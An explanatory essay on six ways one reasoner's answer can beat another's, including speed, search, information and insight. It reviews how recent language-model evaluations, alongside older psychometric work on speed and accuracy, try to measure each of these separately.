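# How a more capable reasoner gives better answers, and whether the ways can be measured separately

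## What makes one answer better than another

A reasoner is any person or AI system that answers questions. Two reasoners often give answers of different quality to the same question, and the difference can have several causes, such as one working faster or knowing a fact that the other lacked. Psychologists have studied such differences between people for more than a century. AI researchers now face the same problem with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions in medicine, mathematics or law. They mostly compare models by benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of questions a model gets right, and nobody can tell from that number alone why one model did better than another.

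A visit to a doctor illustrates how many reasons there can be. A man in his thirties has a sore, swollen left calf, which he blames on football. He has also been short of breath for two days, which he blames on a cold. Two doctors see him, and the second gives the better answer. She could manage that in any of six ways:

1. She reaches the diagnosis in ten minutes where her colleague needs two hours (speed).
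2. She considers eight possible causes where he stops at three, and she works out further what each would imply (search).
3. She has the result of a blood test for the fragments that a dissolving clot leaves behind, and he does not (information).
4. She thinks of a cause that few doctors would bring up, a vein in the pelvis that a neighbouring artery presses flat (creativity).
5. She sees that the calf and the breathlessness are one illness: a clot formed in the leg and part of it travelled to the lungs (insight).
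6. She grasps that the man did not come for the name of a disease. He has a flight tomorrow and wants to know whether he can take it (judgement of what is wanted).

These six dimensions are a working list, not an established taxonomy. Psychologists have published much longer taxonomies of cognitive abilities, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has divided superintelligence into three forms (speed, collective and quality). In *Thinking*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Marvin Minsky (2005) listed eighteen "ways to think" and remarked that no systematic classification of them existed yet. Some of them overlap with the six dimensions. They include extensive search, reformulation (finding a different representation of the problem, which comes close to insight) and simply knowing how to solve the problem, which belongs under information. Minsky was describing methods that a thinker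 switches between when stuck. In his model, mental "Critics" recognise the type of obstacle and activate a method that suits it. For example, the thinker might describe an unfamiliar problem differently, replace a complex problem with a simpler one or, if all else fails, ask somebody for help. His list has no entry for speed or for working out what the asker wants, since neither is a way of getting unstuck.

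### The course of an answer

The dimensions matter at different points in the doctor's work. She first reads the request, and her judgement of what is wanted determines which question she answers. Then she gathers facts, which is where information matters. Next she frames the problem, as two minor complaints or as one serious one. Insight is a change in how she represents the problem that makes a solution easy to reach. She then proposes candidates. The breadth of her search is the number of alternatives she tries, while creativity, the ability to produce candidates that are both original and good, determines whether the flattened vein is among them. Finally, she develops and checks each candidate. The depth of her search is the number of dependent steps she follows in a line of reasoning (if there is a clot in the lung, the oxygen in his blood should be low; if it is low, he should not fly).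 Speed is the rate at which she gets through all these steps, and it matters because the plane leaves tomorrow.

Nobody works through these steps strictly in order. The doctor can return to the framing after seeing a blood result, or to the facts after a late thought about the flight. The sequence has some precedent. Minsky credits the mathematician Henri Poincaré with four stages of discovery: preparing the problem, generating many potential solutions, recognising a promising one and verifying that it works. Poincaré was describing work on problems he had set himself, so he needed no stage for reading someone else's request.

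A language model works through a problem in text. It reads and writes in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and runs a round of computation for each token it writes, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens of working before answering uses far more computation than the same model answering at once. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Many researchers call the answering phase "inference", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "inference-time scaling" as improving a system's capabilities by giving it more computation in that phase. The amount of computation an evaluator allows can change the score considerably. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual practice of allowing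 a modest token budget and one submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

### Three senses of "separate"

Whether anyone can measure the six dimensions separately depends on what "separately" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

Two dimensions are distinct in concept if we can describe a case in which a reasoner improves on one and stays the same on the other. In the doctor's visit, for example, her colleague would gain information but no insight if she handed him the blood result. Two dimensions are separately changeable if an experimenter can make such a change and measure its effect. They vary independently if, across many reasoners, doing well on one doesn't help predict performance on the other.

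Height and weight show that two quantities can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. They are distinct in concept, and weight can change on its own, as when an adult gains ten kilograms over a winter without growing taller. But they do not vary independently. Taller adults are heavier on average, so anyone who knows a person's height can make a fair guess at their weight. This is because the same years of childhood growth add to both.

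Training may play a similar role for AI models. Using more and better text to train a larger model plausibly improves its knowledge, search and framing together. Scores for the three would then rise and fall together across models, even if an experimenter could change each ingredient alone. So a high correlation between two test scores does not show that the tests measure the same thing, and an experiment that changes one ingredient alone does not show that models differ in it independently of the others. Factor analysis, the statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, gives direct evidence only about how abilities vary across systems.

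Correlation also depends on whom one measures. Among boxers in a single weight class, height predicts weight poorly, because their weights hardly differ.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, all small by 2026 standards, on eight kinds of planning task. Each model answered directly, then with step-by-step reasoning, and, in a further condition, with files for recording the states it had explored. A statistical model with two abilities fitted the results better than one with a single ability. Huang and colleagues interpret one ability as judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and the other as judging whether a goal is reachable at all and which intermediate points every route must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning raised the ability to judge single actions but barely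 changed the ability to judge reachability.

For a fixed model, extra test-time compute changed one ability and barely changed the other. This is good evidence that the first can change on its own, but weaker evidence that the two vary independently across systems. If every model in the sample is poor at judging reachability, that ability varies too little to show a correlation with anything. The two abilities might correlate in a sample that included models good at both.

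### The intervention experiment

The most direct way to find out what one ingredient contributes is an intervention experiment, in which the experimenter keeps the model fixed, changes that ingredient from outside and measures the change in score. An experimenter can supply something for each of the six dimensions, and the slower doctor in the example could receive a version of each.

| Dimension | What an experimenter can supply | For the slower doctor |
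|---|---|---|
| Speed | more time | the rest of the afternoon |
| Search | more attempts | a request for five more possible causes |
| Information | the missing documents | the blood result |
| Creativity | a list of options | a printed list that includes the flattened vein |
| Insight | the key idea | the remark that both complaints may be one illness |
| Judgement of what is wanted | a full specification | the sentence "Tell me whether I can fly tomorrow" |

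Of the things that improve an answer, time and attempts are the easiest to give an AI model. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models much larger token budgets than usual and let them resubmit answers up to 999 times. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. However, the researchers used only 12 of its problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to ten million tokens added 0.3 points on the benchmark's own scale.

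Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks by between 6 and 17 points when McFadyen and colleagues counted the best submission in each run. When they counted only the first or the last one, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often submitted a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Extra attempts raise the chance of producing a good answer, but there must still be a way to select it.

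For ingredients other than time and attempts, the experimenter has to write something into the prompt. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with twelve leading models that take images and video as well as text. They split ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and mapped which depend on which. A model may need to work out where the camera stood, for example, before it can put several photographs of a scene in order. For each prerequisite, the researchers put the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing into the prompt.

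On the tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive, the models scored 0.41 unaided and 0.72 with every prerequisite correct. A convenient measure of such a gain is the share of failures that the help removes:

(score with help − score without help) / (1 − score without help)

With these rounded scores it comes to 0.31 / 0.59, a little over half, and Hu and colleagues report 54%. On spatial and temporal tasks, the same kind of help left 72 to 75% of the errors in place. A large part of the models' difficulty with the cognitive tasks came from the steps that reasoning depends on, but because these tasks had the lowest unaided scores, those scores alone would have suggested that reasoning was the main weakness.

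Testing each step alone and repairing the weakest would not have been enough either. In one task, supplying a single prerequisite raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, even though a different prerequisite had the lowest score when tested alone. Across their benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that the prerequisite that helped most was rarely the one the models did worst on.

Inserting their wrong answers lowered scores on perception and spatial tasks, as expected, but raised scores on cognitive tasks for ten of the twelve models. Presumably a wrong answer to an intermediate question still shows which intermediate question is worth asking. If so, an experimenter who inserts an answer to supply a fact also supplies part of a plan, and a gain in score can't be attributed entirely to the fact.

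Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model write a roadmap of intermediate goals for each of 354 mathematics problems. They then tested six other models with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct intermediate answers, allowing eight attempts each time. One of the six solved 96 problems unaided, 123 with the roadmap, and 140 with the intermediate answers as well. In control conditions, it solved 78 with a roadmap from a different problem and 96 with a general instruction to break the problem into parts, so the gains did not come from a longer prompt. It still solved 119 when the right roadmap came with wrong intermediate answers, so most of the roadmap's benefit came from the plan.

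Wang and colleagues also found that the ranking of their two strongest models depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right more often on a single unaided attempt (28.4% against 25.7%), but gpt-oss-20b solved more of the problems when solutions reached with any level of help were counted (60.5% against 51.7%). Part of this reversal comes from breadth of search, since gpt-oss-20b was already ahead over eight unaided attempts (45.5% against 40.4%). Milestone help then added 15.0 points for gpt-oss-20b and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

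"The missing ingredient" can vary from problem to problem. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes hints that mainly supply missing domain knowledge for knowledge-heavy problems and the key reasoning strategy for mathematical ones. Of the six dimensions, the first is information and the second is insight, so an experimenter who pools the two kinds of problem cannot tell which the models lacked. The hints must also not reveal the answer. A strong model wrote them after solving each problem, under instructions to leave out the answer and anything that would make it trivial to recover. The researchers then searched the hints for the answer's text and found four matches, all coincidental.

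None of these experiments gives the model a list of options, which would help to measure creativity, or a full specification, which would help to measure judgement of what is wanted. Any intervention is also limited in what it can reveal. A model that gains nothing from the key idea may already have had it, or may be unable to use it. Wang and colleagues' set consists of problems that a small model failed as a whole although it could solve their steps, so it contains many failures to combine steps. Even so, it is striking how often models could solve each intermediate step alone but never reached the final answer, even when given the roadmap and all the intermediate answers. Every model failed this way on 33 to 48% of the problems, or 24 to 37% after removing probable grading and formatting errors.

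## Speed

The second doctor needed ten minutes for a diagnosis that took her colleague two hours. The total time alone doesn't show whether she went through the same steps twelve times as fast, or worked at his pace but skipped most of them because she recognised the pattern at once.

A language model works in tokens, so its steps are easier to count. People often confuse three quantities: how many tokens a model produces per second, how many tokens it needs to reach an answer, and how long the asker waits. They are related as follows:

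elapsed time = tokens needed / tokens per second + other delays

The other delays include the pause before the first token and, for an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser), the time those tools take. Suppose model A generates 100 tokens per second and needs 20,000 for its answer, while model B generates 40 per second and needs 4,000. Model A is two and a half times as fast per token but takes 200 seconds to produce its answer, compared with 100 seconds for model B.

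A language model's speed is the number of tokens it produces per second. The number of tokens it needs depends on what it knows, how far it searches and how it frames the problem, so that number mostly reflects the other dimensions. The "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes doesn't measure speed either, because it is based on how long a task takes a skilled human, not the model.

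For one model on one service, elapsed time follows the token count closely. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, timed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that each extra token added 0.047 seconds, a rate of about 21 tokens per second. The token count accounted for 99.9% of the variation in running time. Experimenters can therefore measure time in tokens instead of seconds, which avoids the noise caused by busy servers.

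### When a faster answer is a better one

Often a faster reasoner only gives the same answer sooner. The man with the swollen calf flies tomorrow, so correct advice helps him about as much after two hours as after ten minutes. If he were calling from the departure gate, the slower doctor would have nothing useful to tell him before boarding closed.

Speed also matters when the situation changes while the reasoner is thinking. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent this by making a decision's reward depend on the state of the world when the model acts. If the model observes the world at time t and takes Δ to decide, the reward depends on the world at t + Δ, when an excellent reply to the earlier situation may be useless. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, notes that when opportunities are fleeting, faster decisions can be worth more than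 a modest gain in accuracy from slower deliberation.

A third benefit of speed is that it allows more rounds of feedback. A programmer who receives a draft every minute can test and correct many more drafts in an afternoon than one who waits ten minutes for each. Speed makes the extra rounds possible, but the drafts improve because of what the programmer learns in each round. A fast reasoner can also use the time it saves to search more, but then its search has improved as well as its speed.

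### The part that does not speed up

Most work includes steps that faster thinking leaves unchanged. If a fraction f of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a ten-week research project spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments, the researchers think for the other six weeks, so f is 0.6. Thinking 100 times faster would shrink those six weeks to about ten hours, but the four weeks of waiting would remain. The speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5.

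Thinking ten times faster would make the project 2.2 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 2.5 times faster (1/0.4), so a second tenfold gain adds little. Halving the waiting time would then help much more, letting the 100-fold thinkers finish in just over two weeks. The same limit applies to what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, a mind like a human one but much faster, whenever it has to wait for the outside world.

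The formula assumes that the work stays the same and that thinking and waiting do not overlap. Researchers who think quickly might plan the next experiment while the current one runs, or work out that they can skip it. Skipping it saves time through a better choice of experiments, but anyone who timed the whole project would wrongly attribute all of the saving to speed.

### Speed and accuracy in people

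Psychologists have long tried to measure speed and ability separately by designing a different test for each. In 1950 Harold Gulliksen defined a pure speed test as one with an unlimited supply of questions so easy that the test taker gets them all right. The score is the number finished in a fixed time, or the time taken to finish a fixed number. A pure power test has questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, and only correct answers count.

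The psychometrician Wim van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, argues that real tests are always a mixture. Able people sometimes get easy questions wrong, and people take different amounts of time over hard ones even when nobody is timing them. He also points out that speed is the amount of work divided by the time, so response time alone doesn't measure it. Someone who takes 13 seconds to add 375, 229, 58 and 79 may be working faster than someone who takes 9 seconds to add just 375 and 229, because the longer sum takes more work.

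People can usually choose to work faster and make more mistakes, or slower and make fewer. Van der Linden stresses that this speed–accuracy trade-off holds within one person. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to make the same person speed up or slow down. Comparing quick people with slow people can't isolate the trade-off, because the quick ones may also be more able and make fewer mistakes. Ordinary test scores also don't rank people purely by ability, since two equally able people can get different scores if one of them hurried.

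His solution, which van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, set out in full, uses one equation for correctness and another for time. The equation for correctness comes from item response theory, a family of models that predict success on a question from the taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The equation for time is

ln T = β − τ + ε

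Here T is the time a person takes on a question, β is the amount of work the question requires, τ is the person's speed, and ε is random variation. Because the scale is logarithmic, a person whose τ is higher by 0.69 typically takes half as long on every question. A second level of the model estimates how ability and speed correlate across people, and how difficulty and amount of work correlate across questions.

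The model assumes that each person keeps a roughly steady pace. If so, once a person's speed and ability are known, the time they spend on a particular question should not help predict whether they answer it correctly. In data from an American accountancy exam, van der Linden and his co-workers found only a slight warm-up effect, of at most 1.3 seconds on questions that took about a minute. The assumption is less safe for reading tests, where some people read the whole passage first and others go back and forth between the passage and the questions.

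An arithmetic test for the US armed forces shows why the second level is needed. Speed and ability were almost uncorrelated (0.04), but the more able people spent more time on the test, so raw times would have made them look slow. The test was adaptive, so people who did well got harder questions, which tended to need more work.

Across the ability tests that van der Linden reviews, the correlation between speed and ability ranges from −0.65 to 0.30. He attributes this range to able people managing their time better, by hurrying when the limit is tight and slowing down when there is time to spare. If he is right, whether speed and ability vary independently depends partly on the test's time limit, so a single correlation is not enough to establish whether they do.

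### Models against the clock

The trade-off is easier to study in a language model, because the model can attempt the same question many times under different limits without remembering earlier attempts. Wen and colleagues built three games that continue while the model thinks. In one it must cross a road through traffic, in another it steers a snake towards apples that soon vanish, and in the third it cooks alongside a partner who acts independently. The game advances after a set number of tokens, from 4,000 to 32,000. If the model has not chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

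A "planning" agent, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on its thinking time, scored 0.92 out of 1 at the game's slowest pace and 0.05 at its fastest. A "reactive" agent, which used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, had to choose within each step. The game's pace barely affected its score, which fell from 0.89 on easy versions to 0.15 on hard ones.

The planning agent's result also comes close to isolating the effect of speed. If the game advances at fixed intervals of real time, a chip that runs the model eight times as fast allows 32,000 tokens per step instead of 4,000. The model and its reasoning stay the same, so on this reading faster hardware alone would take the agent from near-total failure to near-total success. Wen and colleagues also ran the games in real time, with a step every six minutes, and the planning agent again did badly, scoring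 between 0 and 0.12.

Stopping R1 early did not help. When cut off at its token limit, it scored 0.01, compared with V3's 0.39, mostly because it had not yet chosen a move. The researchers did better by running both models at once and letting V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning just before each move. This combination scored 0.58 at the fastest pace, which suggests that unfinished reasoning can help a model that acts on time.

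A model can also learn to work to a deadline. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) started every agent from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and varied how the agents practised two simple games, Frogger and Snake. One version practised in games that waited for it. When the researchers sped the games up from one step every 400 tokens to one every 50, this version lost at least 97% of its reward. The version trained with their full method practised in games that did not wait, saw each change in the game while still reasoning, and faced gradually tighter limits. It lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on new ones.

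In Snake at the fastest pace, practising against a running clock alone raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55, and adding the other two techniques raised it to 0.85. The model's size and rate of work stayed the same throughout. The evidence comes from one small model and two games, but it means that a test with a deadline measures skill at pacing as well as speed.

Kang and colleagues changed the rate itself by storing the numbers inside Qwen2.5 models with fewer bits, which makes the computation faster but less precise. They tested the models on one day's data for two companies, in a simulated stock exchange that gave better prices to faster traders.

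| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average bits per number | Response time (ms) | Daily yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| 14 | 8 | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 | 7.2 | 713 | 26.5% |
| 14 | 6.4 | 623 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 16 | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 | 8 | 394 | −12.9% |

The larger model earned more as it became faster, until the loss of precision damaged its decisions. The smaller model lost more money when it ran faster. Kang and colleagues suggest that a poor trader who acts sooner can lose money at a higher rate, although some of the extra loss may come from the lower precision. In a second test, the video game Street Fighter, a character could perform only about five actions per second, so a response time below 200 milliseconds brought no benefit. The best setting won 32 of 40 matches, only three more than the standard 8-bit version won in the same number.

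### One model at two speeds

A cleaner way to change the rate is to run the same model on a faster service, which some companies already sell. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, its service produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same Claude model, with no change in capabilities. The speedup does not apply to the wait for the first token. The documentation includes no scores to support the claim of equal quality, but customers could check it by giving both versions the same questions without a deadline.

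When the service launched in February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommended it for live debugging and other urgent work, but not for long autonomous runs. Such runs often include a lot of waiting. If a coding agent spends half its time waiting for tests to finish, producing tokens 2.5 times faster makes the whole job only about 1.4 times faster, or 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.5).

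Speed is probably the easiest of the six dimensions to isolate in this way. Changing the hardware can increase a model's speed without giving it a fact, a plan or a hint. Perhaps for a related reason, Google DeepMind leaves speed out of its list of cognitive faculties.

Comparing two models is much harder. They may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, which is one reason Wen and colleagues warn against using their games to rank models. The models may also run on different chips, with more or less traffic. An experimenter can remove some of these differences by running both models on one machine and counting characters instead of tokens, but only if the makers have released the models for others to run.

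Even then, the two models will do different amounts of work on the same question. In Van der Linden's equation, the amount of work is a property of the question, the same for everyone who attempts it. If one model recalls a theorem and answers in 300 tokens while another derives it in 9,000, the first model's knowledge would appear in the equation as speed. The amount of work may also differ because of propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, one model may check its answer more often before it stops.

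## How far and how widely the reasoner searches

A model is searching when it spends extra tokens checking its answer again or trying a second method after the first has failed. It proposes an idea, works out what follows, and evaluates how promising the result looks. It then continues with that idea or abandons it for another, and finally selects an answer from what it has found.

To explain the swollen calf, the doctor first proposes a torn muscle. She reasons that a tear would have hurt suddenly during the match, and drops the idea when the man says it didn't. She then proposes a clot, traces its possible effects to his lungs and the oxygen in his blood, and keeps that explanation. Considering both causes is search breadth, and tracing the clot's effects through to the oxygen is search depth.

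Language models can add depth or breadth to their search. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes among parallel scaling, in which a model writes many independent responses; sequential scaling, in which it refines its reasoning over successive rounds; and internal scaling, in which it adjusts the length of its own reasoning to the task. Parallel responses add breadth. A single long response can add both, because the model may carry one idea further or drop it and begin another, so the token count alone isn't enough to tell which it did.

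### Why long searches fail

With b options at each of d steps, the number of possible paths is b^d. Three options over ten steps give 3^10 = 59,049 paths, and a doctor who spent one minute on each would need 41 days of nonstop work. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, a reasoner ten times as fast could examine every path only about two steps deeper here in the same time.

Good evaluation helps much more. If the doctor can rule out one of the three options at every step, 2^10 = 1,024 paths remain, and she finishes in 17 hours. Two reasoners who examine the same number of paths can therefore get very different results, depending on which paths they choose.

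Deeper search also gives a reasoner more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability r, and a single wrong step ruins the answer, its chance of getting all d steps right is r^d. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. If it also catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.9% per step and it succeeds 90% of the time. The formula is a simplification, since some mistakes do no harm and one hard step may account for most of the risk, but it shows how small gains from checking each step can add up to a large gain over the whole chain.

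### Many attempts at one question

The simplest way to add breadth is repeated sampling: the experimenter gives a model the same question many times. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20 this comes to 64%, and with 60 attempts to 95%.

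The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while model B always solves the same five and only those. Both score 5% on a single attempt, but after 20 attempts at each problem, A has solved about 64 and B still has five. A small real case falls between these extremes. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one in the web app and one with Epoch's own software. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of them both times.

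A correct answer among the candidates is useful only if it is selected as the final answer, whether by a vote, a checker or the model's own judgement. With p = 5%, about one of 20 attempts is right. If a tempting wrong answer turns up 30% of the time, it gets about six votes and wins. More attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win. After 1,000 attempts, it leads by roughly 300 votes to 50. A vote works when the right answer is the most common one, while a checker that can recognise a correct answer needs it to appear only once.

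Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated sampling could go with the models of that time. They used two sets of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming tasks and one of real software faults. For each problem they drew up to 10,000 attempts, or 250 for the software faults. They then estimated pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If C of N attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate for that problem is

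1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N are all wrong.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time scored 43% with a single attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the problems in one of the mathematics sets with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, because Brown and colleagues graded only the final answer. They read 105 correct solutions that a larger model gave to easier problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%, but that doesn't show that Pythia-160M's reasoning was sound. On the programming tasks, where guessing is nearly useless, no Pythia model of any size solved any problem in 10,000 attempts, because more attempts don't help when the chance of success on each is close enough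 to zero.

The same experiment also isolates selection, because the researchers applied different selectors to the same candidates. The selectors were majority voting, a second model trained to score answers, and a combination of the two. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the harder mathematics set, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same increase in attempts, the best result from any selector rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, a perfect selector would have scored 57 percentage points higher.

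Programs that check answers have faults too. Brown and colleagues found unreliable tests for 11.3% of the software problems, and tests that rejected known correct solutions for 35 of the 122 programming problems they examined. Selection still matters, although current models may well judge their own candidates better than the selectors of 2024 did. McFadyen and colleagues' 2026 models often replaced a good medical answer with a worse one.

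### Whether training widens the search

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model might find solutions it could not have found before, or it might only need fewer attempts to find solutions it could already have found.

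Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 mathematics problems it had not practised.

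| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23 problems at least once. A version trained by other researchers solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved only one that the base model never did. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts the two had.

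They also acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. "What the model can reach" is therefore only well defined for a given number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats pass rates over many attempts as an imperfect proxy for what a base model can do.

The most damaging reply is statistical. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that pass@k values for neighbouring k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. He required evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. He tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. One narrowly met this standard, and none did after he corrected for testing nine at once.

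The limit on response length, which restricts how far a model can search, also distorted this comparison of how widely the models search. With 8,000 tokens per response, one base model reached the limit before finishing in 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained version in 12.2%. Unfinished attempts count as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed without adequate statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with adequate support at 32,000.

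Yang did find the effect in cleaner tests. With 1,060 new problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model after between 11 and 63 attempts, but there was no good evidence that two 7-billion-parameter models did. He also trained small models himself and tested them up to 4,096 attempts. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

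His explanation starts from two competition problems, each of which one base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, training helped with hard problems. The loss came from the 2 to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from.

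Training can also widen the search. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and mostly found the pattern Yue and colleagues had described. But on BoxNet, a task on which the base model rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. For each of 240 questions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues also classified the strategies used in 16 responses from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses.

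That last figure is weaker evidence of new strategies than it looks, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, changing only how often a reasoner uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a fixed number of attempts.

Other replies follow the change during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total doesn't show how many were gained and lost. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can extend it.

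These results vary with the task, the model and the length of training, and most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so I would not draw a general law from them in either direction. The firmer finding for measurement is that training can raise the score on one attempt, which depends on what the model tries first, while lowering the score over hundreds of attempts, which depends on the full range of what it tries.

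### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More depth can also make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when this happens and tested nine reasoning models from that year on them. In one set-up, they asked a model for more or less reasoning. In the other, they let it reason without specifying how much, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

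The simplest task was a counting question with irrelevant material in the middle. The prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning. In the long reasoning, it first got distracted by the numbers, then considered the simple answer, then returned to the numbers.

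DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, when the prompt contained five distractions. This comparison is harder to interpret because a model may write more when it is already confused, in which case the extra length would result from the failure and not cause it. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, which supports this explanation. Opus 4's result appeared in both set-ups, so it is stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

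In another task, the models predicted 500 students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this shift. Whether extra reasoning did harm therefore depended on how much information the model had. This is an interaction, meaning that the gain from one ingredient depends on how much of another is present.

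Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and they designed most of their tasks to provoke one. Their experiments therefore show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

A test from September 2026 shows what search can achieve with a recent model and a nearly perfect selector. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 unsolved conjectures from them, looking for the most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how five models tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude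 Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

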